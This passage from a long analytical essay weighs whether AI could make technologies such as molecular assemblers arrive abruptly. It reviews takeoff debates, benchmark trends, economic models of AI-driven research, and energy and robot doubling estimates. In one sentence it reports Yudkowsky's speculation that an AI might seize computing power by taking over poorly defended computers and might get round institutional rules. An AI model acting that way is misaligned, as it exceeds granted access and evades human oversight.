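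The participant also expected fewer jumps where many people are already working hard on a problem, because they will have found the easy improvements. Some apparent jumps only show that people have switched to a better product. Petroleum use rose very fast after about 1850, but that does not mean people suddenly became much better at lighting or heating their homes.

A jump is more likely at one stage of a technology than at others if there is a known reason to expect it there. The participant thought people could have identified such a reason in advance for nuclear weapons and spaceflight, although this might be hindsight. For assemblers, the obvious candidate is self-copying, unless nearly self-sufficient factories come first.

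## Whether AI itself could arrive abruptly

Self-copying is the main reason to expect assemblers to change manufacturing quickly, and software already has something close to it. Once a company has finished an AI program, it can copy it onto thousands of computers within hours. This removes most of the building stage from *b*, the time needed to build, test and scale up the product. The company still has to test the program and find computers to run it on.

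### When machines wait for a design

The computers needed for AI may exist before the program does, whereas with assemblers, the designs would be finished before the machine that could build them. Writers on AI use the term "hardware overhang" for existing computing power that people could use at once if somebody found a better program. Suppose a company owns a million chips and discovers a program that can do a researcher's work. If each copy needs a million chips, the company gains one researcher, but if each copy needs a thousand, it gains a thousand researchers on the first day without making any new chips.

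In 2008 Eliezer Yudkowsky thought the overhang was very large. Processors then ran at about two billion cycles a second, while a brain cell fires perhaps a hundred times a second. He suspected that a medium-sized cluster of computers running the right program could think much faster than a person, and that finding this program could produce a huge, sudden advance.

The history of language models gives a rough measure of one such overhang. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reports that better methods cut the training time needed to match GPT-2, a language model from 2019, by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. Unless those methods depend on newer chips, the computers of 2019 could have trained such a model hundreds of times faster if anyone had known how. A large overhang causes a sudden jump only if one discovery releases most of it.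 Researchers found these improvements one after another, so training time fell over seven years, by an average factor of about 2.5 a year.

Researchers also need the machines to find better programs. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used 10% of its research computing in 2024 for final training runs and 90% for experiments. They also cite evidence that training methods have improved by a factor of about 2.5 a year at the largest scale but only 1.5 a year at small scale. If that is right, some improvements help only on large computers, and nobody could have confirmed them before those computers existed. Similarly, Los Alamos could not properly design its plutonium bomb until a reactor had made some plutonium.

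If AI needs larger computers, it is subject to the delays of physical manufacturing. The computing power that companies use to train leading models has grown by a factor of four to five each year since 2010. To keep this up, they must buy chips, build data centres and find electricity for them. An AI program can be copied almost instantly once it exists, but training it may have to wait until a data centre is built.

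### Yudkowsky's case for a jump

Yudkowsky and Robin Hanson argued about AI on the blog Overcoming Bias in late 2008. Their exchange became the book *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). "Foom" is slang for an extremely rapid rise in an AI's abilities.

Yudkowsky's main argument was that an AI could reinvest its improvements in itself. An investor who spends the interest on a bond receives the same amount every year, while one who uses it to buy more bonds gets compound growth. People had improved computers using brains that stayed much the same, but an AI that redesigned itself would become better at redesigning itself. Yudkowsky thought this loop would either peter out or accelerate sharply, because anything in between would need diminishing returns of exactly the right strength, which he considered unlikely.

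To put his reasoning into an equation, let *y* be the AI's ability and suppose it grows at a rate proportional to *y*ᵖ. If *p* is 1, ability grows by the same percentage every year. If *p* is less than 1, the percentage falls as the AI improves, and if *p* is greater than 1, it rises without limit. Steady percentage growth therefore does seem to need the coincidence that *p* is exactly 1.

But the equation leaves out everything people add, such as chips and researchers. If people increase both by a steady percentage each year, ability also settles into steady percentage growth for any *p* below 1. Gradual growth is then much easier to get than Yudkowsky suggested, at least while the chips and researchers keep increasing.

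He had other reasons to expect a jump. An AI that was improving slowly might suddenly gain much more computing power by renting it or taking over poorly defended computers on the internet. In *Cascades, Cycles, Insight*, an essay from the same debate, he pointed out that humans and chimpanzees share 95% of their genetic material, yet human brains are far more capable. He guessed that one improvement had led to another. He expected a sharp change in AI when a program understood AI research as well as human researchers do. He did not think anyone could calculate how fast AI would improve, which makes his prediction hard to test before the event.

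### Hanson on small and narrow innovations

Hanson objected that Drexler gave no mechanism for a sudden arrival. Yudkowsky offered mechanisms, but Hanson doubted they were strong enough. In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor Robin Hanson, April 20, 2016* (2016), he argued that the human brain seems to have many modules with different structures, and that one task may use many of them, so improving a single module would do little for the whole. If a task uses twenty modules for equal lengths of time, making one infinitely fast saves only 5% of the time.

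He also thought innovations are usually narrow in scope. Google's software, for example, gave it a large advantage in its industry but a small one compared with the world economy. Other groups can usually copy an innovation or trade for what it produces, so he did not expect one AI to pull far ahead of everyone else. Without specific reasons to think AI was different, he would use the past fifty years of ordinary software as a guide.

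AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* (2019) records Hanson's evidence on how "lumpy" innovation is, meaning how much of it comes in large steps. He said that in every academic field, the most cited papers receive a fairly small share of all citations, and that the performance of the best locomotives improved fairly smoothly since about 1800. He agreed that AlphaGo, the program that beat a world champion at the board game Go, was a lump, but thought computing had produced similar ones over the previous seventy years.

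Citations count how often researchers mention a paper, which is only an indirect measure of how much it improved a machine. A contest to train a small language model as fast as possible gives more direct evidence. According to The Decoder, 82 successive improvements made the training 33 times faster, an average of about 4% per improvement, which fits Hanson's view well. However, the contestants started with a method that already worked, so their record leaves out the original inventions, where a large jump would be most likely.

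Hanson's account of human origins also supports Yudkowsky's position. In the 2019 interview, Hanson said that human brains have much the same architecture as chimpanzee brains, but that our ancestors became somewhat better at watching, imitating and communicating, until they could accumulate knowledge from one generation to the next. If so, modest improvements had enormous effects once they crossed a threshold, and the same might happen with an AI that researchers improve in small steps.

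### Christiano on the slightly worse version

The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano also expects gradual change. In *Takeoff speeds* (2018), he argued that a slightly worse version of something is easier to make than the thing itself, so somebody will probably make the worse version first. A slightly worse version of an extremely capable AI would already transform the world, so the extremely capable one would add a smaller change when it arrived. This argument does not depend on how many parts intelligence has.

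He proposed calling a takeoff slow if world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Even a slow takeoff would be very fast by ordinary standards. Output has to grow about 19% a year to double in four years, while at 3% a year doubling takes about 23 years.

Yudkowsky replied in a 2021 exchange with Christiano on the Effective Altruism Forum. He agreed that an earlier, weaker version nearly always exists, but denied that it has nearly as much effect. An hour before the first nuclear reactor sustained a chain reaction, it was almost able to do so but still produced no useful power. Chimpanzees have most of what a human brain has, but they do not get a tenth of the way to the Moon.

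Christiano's explanation for the chimpanzees is that evolution did not select them for usefulness. Companies do try to make AI useful, so he expects its usefulness to grow more smoothly. Yudkowsky thought this showed that AI might develop differently from brains but was no reason to expect it to develop smoothly.

They also disagreed about whether world output would track AI progress. Yudkowsky noted that researchers can already design a vaccine in a day, so designing one in an hour would help very little while approval takes much longer. He expected intermediate AI systems to be held back by rules and institutions, and output to stay on its trend until an AI was powerful enough to get round them. Christiano's test could then indicate a fast takeoff even if the technology had improved gradually. Christiano gave a fast takeoff about a one in three chance, according to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano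 On AI Takeoff Speeds*.

Developments since these debates don't fully match any of the three positions. In 2019 Hanson thought human-level AI was at least a century away and that intelligence consisted mostly of specific tools. Since then, companies have trained single models that can write software, translate and solve mathematical problems, so general methods have achieved more than his view suggested. Yudkowsky expected the sharpest rise to come from a program that redesigned itself. So far, progress has also depended on the leading companies using much more computing power and roughly doubling or tripling their staff each year.

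Christiano was right that weaker versions would come first and that people would pay for them. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that AI companies' revenue has roughly tripled each year. But they also cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives, nine in ten of whom said AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years. World output has not come close to doubling in four years, so his test has no result yet.

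### A benchmark that jumped and an index that did not

Recent AI progress seems sudden by one measure but not by another. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar puzzle games whose rules the player must work out while playing. People can solve all of them. According to the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the best of the leading AI models scored 0.5% when the test came out in March 2026. The foundation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra had reached 62.7% by 3 September under the same standard conditions.

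The research group Epoch AI combines many tests into a single Capabilities Index. Its *GPT-6 Astra* (2026) gives the model of that name a score of 167, compared with 150 for GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025. That is a rise of about 16 points a year. Epoch puts the trend since September 2024 at 14 points a year, so GPT-6 Astra was less than two months ahead of it. By AI Impacts' method, this is far short of a ten-year discontinuity. Nobody can do the same calculation for ARC-AGI-3, because the test has no trend from before March 2026.

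Both measures can be right, because a test score does not rise in proportion to ability. While the questions are much too hard, a model can improve a great deal and still get almost none of them right. Once they come within its reach, a little more ability raises the score a lot. Near the top, the score levels off again. A common formula for this S-shaped curve is

score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−*a*(*c* − *h*)))

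where *c* is the model's ability, *h* is the difficulty of the test, and *a* sets how steep the curve is. If the formula holds, the logarithm of the odds, ln(score ÷ (1 − score)), rises in a straight line as ability rises.

| Date in 2026 | Best score on ARC-AGI-3 | Logarithm of the odds |
|---|---|---|
| March | 0.5% | −5.3 |
| 24 July | 30.2% | −0.8 |
| 3 September | 62.7% | 0.5 |

The last column rose by about 1.1 a month until July and about 1.0 a month after that. Steady growth in ability could therefore have produced the whole jump. Three scores are too few to show that it did, especially since a few lucky successes can change the logarithm a lot when the score is close to zero.

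Test conditions also affect scores. On the same day in September, GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% when the foundation connected it to the games through different software, which used OpenAI's own features for managing the model's working memory. Comparing that score with the 0.5% from March would count the effect of the different software as progress made over those six months.

An index has the opposite weakness, because it can hide a jump. If one ability out of twenty improved suddenly, the average might barely move, even if that ability was the one needed for AI research. A point on the index also doesn't represent a fixed amount of economic or scientific value, so the next 15 points could matter much more than the last 15. The index has not always risen at a steady rate either. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* estimates that the best score rose about 90% faster after April 2024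 than before.

Growth in computing power and better methods can account for most of the recent trend. Cunningham and colleagues use an estimate that the index rises 6.5 points whenever effective computing power (computing multiplied by the efficiency of the methods) grows by a factor of about 2.7. If efficiency triples every year and the computing used for training grows four- to fivefold, the index should rise 16 to 18 points a year, slightly more than Epoch has measured. More than half of that rise would come from additional computing. If companies could not get the chips or electricity, progress would slow unless better methods made up the difference.

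### Whether AI is speeding up AI research

AI could make up the difference itself if it helped researchers find better methods fast enough. Cunningham and his eight co-authors, all economists, define "self-sustaining acceleration" as progress that keeps getting faster even when the number of researchers and the supply of computing stay the same. In their model, this depends on multiplying three numbers:

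- For every 1% increase in research effort, methods eventually become about 1% more efficient.
- For every additional point on Epoch's index, AI makes research about 9% more productive.
- For every 2.7-fold increase in the efficiency of methods, the index rises about 6.5 points.

The product is 1 × 0.09 × 6.5, or about 0.59. Acceleration sustains itself only if the product is above 1, which would require each point on the index to make research at least 15% more productive.

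Feedback below that level could still make AI research much faster. Each improvement leads to a further one 0.59 times as large, and the series 1 + 0.59 + 0.59² + … adds up to about 2.4. If the three numbers stayed constant, methods would eventually improve about 2.4 times as fast as they would without the feedback. At 14% per point, they would eventually improve about eleven times as fast, although progress would take a long time to reach that speed.

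The 9% is a rough calculation from engineers' own reports of how much AI helps them, and such reports differ widely. Technical workers in one survey thought AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive, while Anthropic's report on its Claude Mythos Preview model puts the figure at about four times. Cunningham and colleagues think the true value has been rising. Two of them describe the calibration as very loose in a note published by METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and say they cannot rule out "an extended and rapid acceleration in capabilities".

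An acceleration could also be temporary. Suppose two processes each account for half the cost of training a model, and AI makes one of them ten times cheaper. The total cost falls by 45%. Making that process free would save only another 5% of the original cost, so further progress would depend on the other process. Cunningham and colleagues call this a growth spurt. They expect AI to help most where people can check results easily, for example in making a finished model run faster, and less in designing new kinds of model.

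*An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an AI agent to a robot that helps pick apples. Several researchers had observed that agents could contribute to AI research by themselves but found only the easiest improvements, the low-hanging fruit. METR's test with the language-model contest fits this description. METR gave six AI models the fast training program that people had reached by March 2026 and let them spend up to $10,000 on improving it. The Decoder reports that they made only small contributions. By METR's very uncertain estimate, human contestants needed about 16 hours, worth around $2,500, for each 1% gain in speed, so $10,000 of human work would also have produced a gain of only about 4%. The contestants spent much of their time on ideas that failed.

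AI companies now rely heavily on AI in their own work. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes how the company's staff wrote their own code until 2023, then copied short pieces from chatbots, and later used agents that could write whole files. The company says its Claude models were writing over 80% of the code it added to its software by May 2026. An OpenAI chart, discussed by Willison (2026), shows that the median researcher there went from spending almost nothing on AI in February 2026 to about $600 a day in late August. These figures show that researchers use AI a great deal, but they don't measure how many more discoveries researchers make with it.

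### More code without as many more products

In a study of programmers, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that AI tools raised coding activity by as much as 180% but software releases by only 30%. Downloads did not increase to match, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026).

Suppose AI made writing code 2.8 times as fast, the top of the range, and changed nothing else. A 30% rise in releases would then mean that writing code had taken about 36% of the time behind each release. The rest would have gone to work such as deciding what to make, reviewing the code and testing it. Other explanations are possible. For example, programmers may have used the extra code to extend existing products, or much of it may not have been very useful.

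Software should be an easy case for design-ahead, because a finished program needs no factory and costs almost nothing to copy. If a large increase in coding produces only a modest increase in software releases, a large stock of designs for physical goods could take longer to turn into products.

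## How to judge claims that AI will make physical technologies arrive suddenly

Some forecasters expect AI to overcome the delays in making physical products, because AIs would develop the tools and run the factories as well as supply the designs. Ajeya Cotra, who studies the future of AI, has made one of the boldest of these predictions, which Jean-Stanislas Denain and Anson Ho quote in Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026). She expects a vast population of superhuman AIs to invent technologies radically faster than people could. "A year or two into this process", she expects them to have developed things like molecular nanotechnology or spacecraft that travel at nearly the speed of light.

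The year or two begins when AIs take over AI research, so the claim does not give a calendar date. Cotra made a looser prediction in February 2026. She told the interviewer Rob Wiblin there was a pretty good chance that the world of 2050 would differ from today's as much as today's differs from the world of hunter-gatherers. If AIs took over AI research in 2030 and then needed fifteen years to develop nanotechnology, that prediction could still come true, but the claim about a year or two would be wrong.

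Drexler expected people to finish their designs before the assembler arrived. In Cotra's account, AIs could produce designs when they were needed, so people would not have to design ahead, and the design time *d* would shrink to almost nothing. But the AIs would also have to make the tool arrive sooner (an earlier *T*) and shorten *b*, the time for building, testing and scaling up. Most of her claim is therefore about work that a stock of designs does not replace.

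Denain and Ho divide the argument into two claims. The first is that AIs will become far more capable soon after they take over AI research. They find this plausible, or at least see no bottleneck clearly strong enough to prevent it, although the economists' estimates in the previous section leave the matter open. The second is that such AIs could then develop these technologies within a couple of years, which is true only if the main obstacle is a shortage of very able workers. Denain and Ho complain that people have thought carefully about the first claim but have rarely worked out how hard any particular technology would be to develop.

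Cotra's two examples are hard in different ways. Accelerating a one-tonne spacecraft to 99% of the speed of light takes at least 5.5 × 10²⁰ joules, about five years of the world's present electricity production, even if none is wasted. A one-gram probe needs a millionth as much, which a large power station produces in about a week. Developing an assembler would take little energy but a great deal of chemistry that nobody has demonstrated.

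### Analysing one technology at a time

Epoch AI proposes a procedure with three steps:

1. Choose a technology and define it concretely. One example is a probe that can land in another star system, build copies of itself from local materials and launch them at a large fraction of the speed of light.
2. State what the AIs can do. An analyst might assume that each AI can replace a remote worker and runs on one H100, an Nvidia chip, or might specify how many AIs there are, how fast they think and what machines they control.
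3. Estimate how long these AIs would take to develop the technology, or what resources they would need.

Stuart Armstrong and Anders Sandberg did similar work on self-copying probes. They combined a probe design from the 1980s with a procedure for taking planets apart, and argued that within decades humanity could launch a project to colonise the whole reachable universe. But they did not ask how much sooner AIs could do it. Economists more often ask what AI would do to GDP, which is a poor guide to particular inventions, since even a hundredfold rise in world output would not show whether assemblers existed.

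Denain and Ho show that such analysis can succeed by citing Tsiolkovsky's calculation, which came 41 years before a rocket first reached space, and Clarke's proposal for communications satellites, which was about 19 years early. They admit that they chose these cases to make their point, and that the record might look far worse if anyone could see all the failed attempts.

The two cases also support only part of the procedure, because neither man's calculations showed how long the work would take. Denain and Ho say their task is easier than forecasting because it is mostly about finding a plausible route. But their third step is to estimate how long the AIs would take, and Cotra's claim needs support on exactly that point.

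The second step is hard because nobody knows what superintelligent AIs could do. Denain and Ho suggest considering a billion AIs that are only as good as the best human experts. If those AIs could develop molecular nanotechnology within a few years, a billion cleverer ones surely could too. If they would need forty years, cleverer ones might still find a quicker way. That result would not refute the claim, but it would show how much the claim depends on abilities beyond those of human experts.

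### Solar panels that power the making of more solar panels

Damon Binder, a researcher at Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), was the only person Denain and Ho could think of who had publicly combined exploratory engineering with explicit assumptions about AI. In *The AI industrial explosion part 4 cheap power*, he asks: if robots did all the work, how quickly could a solar power system produce enough energy to build another one?

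A solar panel that takes 100 megajoules to make and produces 10 megajoules a day has an energy payback time of ten days. If all the energy from such panels goes into making more of them, their number can grow by at most 10% a day, which would double it in about a week.

Present solar farms take about a year to generate as much energy as was used to build them, because most of their material serves to keep them working outdoors for decades. Binder designs everything to last one year. His panel is a plastic film weighing about 100 grams per square metre, which robots roll out over the ground and fasten with steel staples. The film contains two layers of perovskite, a type of crystal that absorbs light strongly. Each layer is half a thousandth of a millimetre thick. Batteries made from iron ore store power for the night, and aluminium lines carry it 1,000 kilometres.

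A sunny site receives about 200 watts per square metre, averaged over day and night. The film converts 25% of this to electricity and loses a fifth of that to dust, heat and other causes, leaving 200 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 40 watts. Making a square metre of film takes 4.08 megajoules, which the film generates in about 28 hours. The whole system takes 10.4 days to generate the energy used to make it, and nearly two-thirds of that energy goes into cables, converters and transmission lines.

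Factories take energy to build as well. In a slowly growing economy this matters little, because a factory spreads the cost over decades of output. If the economy grows at a rate *g* per day, the average machine is only 1/*g* days old and has had little time to repay what it cost. Binder's growth rate therefore has to satisfy

*g* × (10.4 + 154*g*) = 1

The 154 is a sum over 36 manufacturing processes. For each process, Binder multiplies its share of the 10.4 days by the time its machinery must run to process as much energy as went into building that machinery. Aluminium smelting contributes the most, at 2.97 days × about 16 days, or 46. Solving the equation gives a growth rate of about 5.4% a day, which doubles the system every 13 days. Adding the time needed to process materials and build the factories raises the doubling time to 16 days.

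Leaving those delays aside, the doubling time of 13 days falls to about 7 if the power is used next to the panels, and rises to 32 if the factories are as elaborate as today's. The light, short-lived design has the largest effect, cutting the payback time from about a year to ten days, a factor of about 35.

Parts of that design are unproven. Perovskite cells of the kind it needs have reached 28% efficiency in the laboratory, but nobody has deployed them on a large scale. Researchers have tested one catalyst in the batteries for only hundreds of hours, far less than the 8,760 hours in a year. Yet early failures would slow growth only slightly, because most of the equipment at any moment would be too new to have failed. If the panels, lines and batteries all wore out after 60 days but the factories lasted, the right-hand side of the equation would become 1 − e^(−60*g*), and the doubling time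 would rise only from 12.9 days to 13.3. The short life would be a greater burden once growth stopped, because robots would have to replace the panels, lines and batteries six times a year.

Binder's result depends most heavily on his assumption that robots are plentiful and can do all the work. He presents the doubling time as a minimum set by energy, which other industries could lengthen. Robots, vehicles and computer chips have long supply chains, and he finds them harder to analyse from first principles. By his figures, if robots replaced all workers in the present American economy and factories ran at emergency rates, its shortest doubling time would be about seven months. Making energy completely free would cut that only to about five and a half months, because machine tools and steel would then limit growth.

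The calculation also describes copying a system whose design is already known. It helps estimate *b* for solar power but can't be used to predict when an assembler could be built, and Binder deliberately leaves atomically precise manufacturing out of the design. He expects nanotechnology would still need batteries and power lines limited by the same physics, so it would not multiply much faster unless it could do everything locally. If it could, he cannot rule out energy production doubling within several days.

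### How quickly robots could multiply

In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, Binder (2026) estimates how fast the whole economy's physical output could grow if AGI, an AI able to do the work people do at a competitive cost, already existed and technology otherwise stayed the same. Using US government data on what 402 industries bought from one another in 2017, he calculates that output would double about once a year if the industries reinvested everything they made. Output can't grow that fast now because new factories would have no workers, so people consume about four-fifths of what they produce and mostly invest the rest in replacing worn-out equipment.

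A robot that cost $30,000 and worked day and night in place of someone paid $30 an hour would pay for itself in six weeks. But few such robots exist today, and the machine tools for making them are scarce, so growth would start more slowly. In Binder's model, electricity generation doubles in about four years and again in another two.

Those first four years are longer than the whole period in Cotra's claim. However much AIs knew about propulsion, they would have to wait for power stations to be built before they could launch a one-tonne craft at nearly the speed of light. But they would not have to wait for the economy to double if a project needed only a few hundred laboratories.

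Binder also answers the objection that robots may be unable to do some jobs. If people still had to do one task in twenty, workers freed from the other nineteen could take it over, and production could grow twentyfold before it ran short of labour. This assumes that the freed workers can learn the remaining task. He accepts that slow adoption could delay growth by a few years, but calls that a rounding error when nobody knows whether AGI will arrive in 2030 or 2050. That comparison is reasonable if the question is whether an industrial explosion will ever happen, but a delay of a few years could determine whether it would be sudden.

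Vasco Grilo reposted Moorhouse's *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), an interview with Binder, and commented that Binder's analyses show an industrial explosion is possible but give very little indication of how likely it is. Binder calculates how fast an economy could expand if it reinvested everything, and gives separate, less exact reasons why companies and countries would come close to doing so. The main one is competition, since any country that refused robots would fall behind one that allowed them.

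Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a self-described rough research note, puts nanotechnology in the last of three stages of AI-driven industrial growth. First, AIs would direct human workers, which might raise physical output about tenfold by making workers and firms more productive and by moving office staff into manual jobs. Robots would then replace the workers and build more robots. Much smaller machines would take over only when ordinary robots approached the limits of how fast they could multiply. Forethought expects this growth to start after AI software has begun improving rapidly, and to be slower than the software's improvement. A company can run millions of copies of a new AI at once, but would need years to build millions of robots.

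Forethought estimates that the number of robots would first double in about a year, though its appendix also gives "a few years". One reason is that American manufacturers produce goods each year worth about half as much as their buildings and equipment. If they produced only buildings and equipment, they would double what they have in about two years, and better management by AI might shorten that. Growth would then speed up as factories gained experience. Based on the history of other industries, Forethought expects the number of robots to double one to five times before the growth rate doubles.

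These figures are enough to work out how long it would take before robots doubled every week. If the first doubling takes a year and the growth rate doubles after every three doublings, the answer is about six years:

3 × (1 + ½ + ¼ + … + 1/32) ≈ 5.9 years

If the growth rate instead doubles each time the number of robots doubles, robots reach weekly doubling in about two years. If it takes five doublings, they reach it in about ten. Starting with a doubling time of three years triples all these figures. Weekly doubling within two years therefore needs both a short initial doubling time and unusually quick learning. However, Forethought allows that AIs might develop advanced nanotechnology without waiting for an industrial explosion.

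Cotra thinks the shortage of robot bodies may be less serious than it appears. In Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, she leans towards the view that humanoid robots are not very useful today mainly because the AI controlling them isn't good enough. AIs that learned to control these robots well could start with the ones people had already made. Production is perhaps 10,000 a year and rising. Better software would not produce motors or gears, though, so *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026) bases its estimates partly on how long factories take to build and how quickly suppliers can make components.

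### What very capable AIs would still have to wait for

Dario Amodei runs the AI company Anthropic and expects AI to speed up science enormously, so he has no obvious reason to exaggerate the obstacles. In his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, he suggested asking how much extra intelligence helps with each task and what else the task requires. Hiring more pilots does little for an air force that has run out of planes. Similarly, a "country of geniuses" in a data centre, his term for powerful AI, would be limited by, among other things, experiments that take a fixed time, data that nobody has collected and people who refuse to cooperate. It also could not predict some very complex systems or change the laws of physics.

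Experiments are the most relevant of these to nanotechnology. Scientists often have to do them in sequence, because each depends on the result of the last. But Amodei rejected the view that intelligence beyond the human level would add very little, since AIs could direct people and laboratories as well as analyse results. He expected the truth to lie between the extremes and to vary by field.

A participant in the LessWrong discussion *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace* doubted that such limits are fixed, and asked how anyone could be confident that there was no way to speed them up or avoid them. This is a fair reply to a general list of bottlenecks. Protein designers, for example, once made up for poor predictions by testing tens of thousands of designs, but needed far fewer tests once their predictions improved. Still, the possibility of a way around the limits doesn't support an estimate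 of one or two years unless somebody can say what the way is and how long it would take.

How much AI can speed up technological progress depends on how much of the work it cannot speed up. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that AIs able to replace human researchers would produce a century of technological progress in a decade. If AI made all the thinking 100 times faster and left everything else unchanged, progress would be ten times faster only if thinking now took up at least 91% of the time. *The future will be weirder than that* considers 500 years of technology in about five years. To achieve that, the same AIs would have to make the laboratory work faster too, unless thinking now took up 100% of the time, with no waiting for experiments.

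People may be slow to use a technology even after it works. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to spread gradually, as earlier technologies did. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a critique of their view from AI Futures Project, quotes them as saying that many organisations making important predictions about people still use decades-old statistical methods. A major reason is safety. For example, a tool for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, seemed accurate when its maker tested it, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms.

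Binder, however, notes that people took up generative AI faster than the personal computer or the internet. A speaker in Epoch AI's podcast *AI in 2040* says that AI has spread extraordinarily fast and that the expected roadblocks don't seem to exist in practice. These observations can be consistent with Narayanan and Kapoor's, because someone can start using a chatbot in a minute and ignore its mistakes, while a hospital has to know how often a tool will fail. An assembler that made medical implants would be more like the sepsis tool, while one that made stronger cable might spread much faster.

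Slow adoption is also a weaker objection to Cotra's claim than to Drexler's. She predicts that AIs will develop nanotechnology, which they could do in a private laboratory before anyone else had agreed to use it. The delays that Narayanan and Kapoor describe apply fully to a claim that nanotechnology will transform daily life within two years.

Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, argue that prominent disputes about the future of AI are mostly about how technology has changed and will change, a philosophical question, and less about the technologies themselves. A person who thinks of the atomic bomb and one who thinks of hospital software can look at the same AI and expect different things. One way to reduce this problem is to ask each of them how long particular pieces of work will take.

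### Five questions to ask

A reader who meets a claim that AI will soon produce some physical technology can put these questions to it:

1. What exactly is the tool, and what must it be able to do?
2. Which steps are missing between the best working device today and that tool, and which of them need experiments that no simulation can replace?
3. How long would each step take without AI?
4. Which steps would AI shorten, by what means and by how much?
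5. What could happen in the next two years that would count against the claim?

Someone who cannot answer the second question may still be right, but has no basis for a figure like two years. The third question matters because "a hundred times faster" is meaningless without a baseline.

### The questions applied to an assembler

One example is an assembler that builds with diamond-like carbon and can make all of its own parts. The best published work towards it is still CBN Nano Technologies' short carbon chains on cold silicon. The table lists the main steps that remain, with numbers invented for illustration. The last column assumes that AI reduces thinking time to zero but doesn't speed up laboratory work.

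| Missing step | Years without AI | Share that is laboratory work | Years left if thinking takes no time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find enough reactions to build solid objects | 10–20 | 50% | 5–10 |
| Cut failures to about one in a million | 5–10 | 80% | 4–8 |
| Run many tools at once without checking each step | 5–10 | 60% | 3–6 |
| Build and test moving parts | 4–8 | 50% | 2–4 |
| Join them into a machine that makes its own parts | 10–20 | 60% | 6–12 |
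| Total, one after another | 34–68 | | 20–40 |

On these numbers, AIs that could think infinitely fast would still need 20 to 40 years. To finish in two years, they would have to do the laboratory work 10 to 20 times faster, or 5 to 10 times faster if they could also halve the total by overlapping steps. A reader who thinks the ranges are wrong can replace them and redo the sum, which makes the disagreement about something specific, such as how long it takes to find a new reaction.

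AIs could speed up the laboratory work by choosing better experiments. With a more accurate calculation of bond strengths, for example, CBN's researchers might have known in advance that their first tool would often pull silicon out of the surface. AIs could also use more equipment and keep it running all night.

More equipment would greatly speed up reliability testing. By the statistical method that CBN's researchers use, showing that a reaction fails no more than once in a million attempts takes about 3.8 million successes in a row. If each attempt took ten minutes, one microscope would need 72 years, while a thousand microscopes would need less than a month. But somebody would first have to build a thousand microscopes that work in a vacuum near absolute zero, with the usual manufacturing delays. More microscopes would speed up the search for reactions less if each discovery determined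 what to try next, and they would hardly speed up a test of whether a bearing wears out after a year.

The fifth question is harder to answer, because the period Cotra's claim covers may not have begun within two years. If people are still doing much of the AI research in October 2028, the absence of an assembler will not be evidence against her claim. Her claim will look much weaker if AIs have by then been doing nearly all AI research for more than a year and have had access to well-equipped laboratories, but the best structures are still short chains and flat patterns.

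Researchers can measure the speed of laboratory work whether or not the two-year countdown has started. They could choose a standard task, such as finding a molecule that performs a new reaction correctly 99 times out of 100, record how long it takes now, and repeat it in 2028 with the best AIs directing the work. If the time had only halved, the illustrative figures imply that the work would still have to become five to ten times faster for the two-year claim to hold, and supporters would have to explain how. Sceptics would have to explain which later step would be slower if the time had fallen twentyfold. Publishing the result would make it more informative, since a company or government close to a working assembler might prefer to keep its progress secret.
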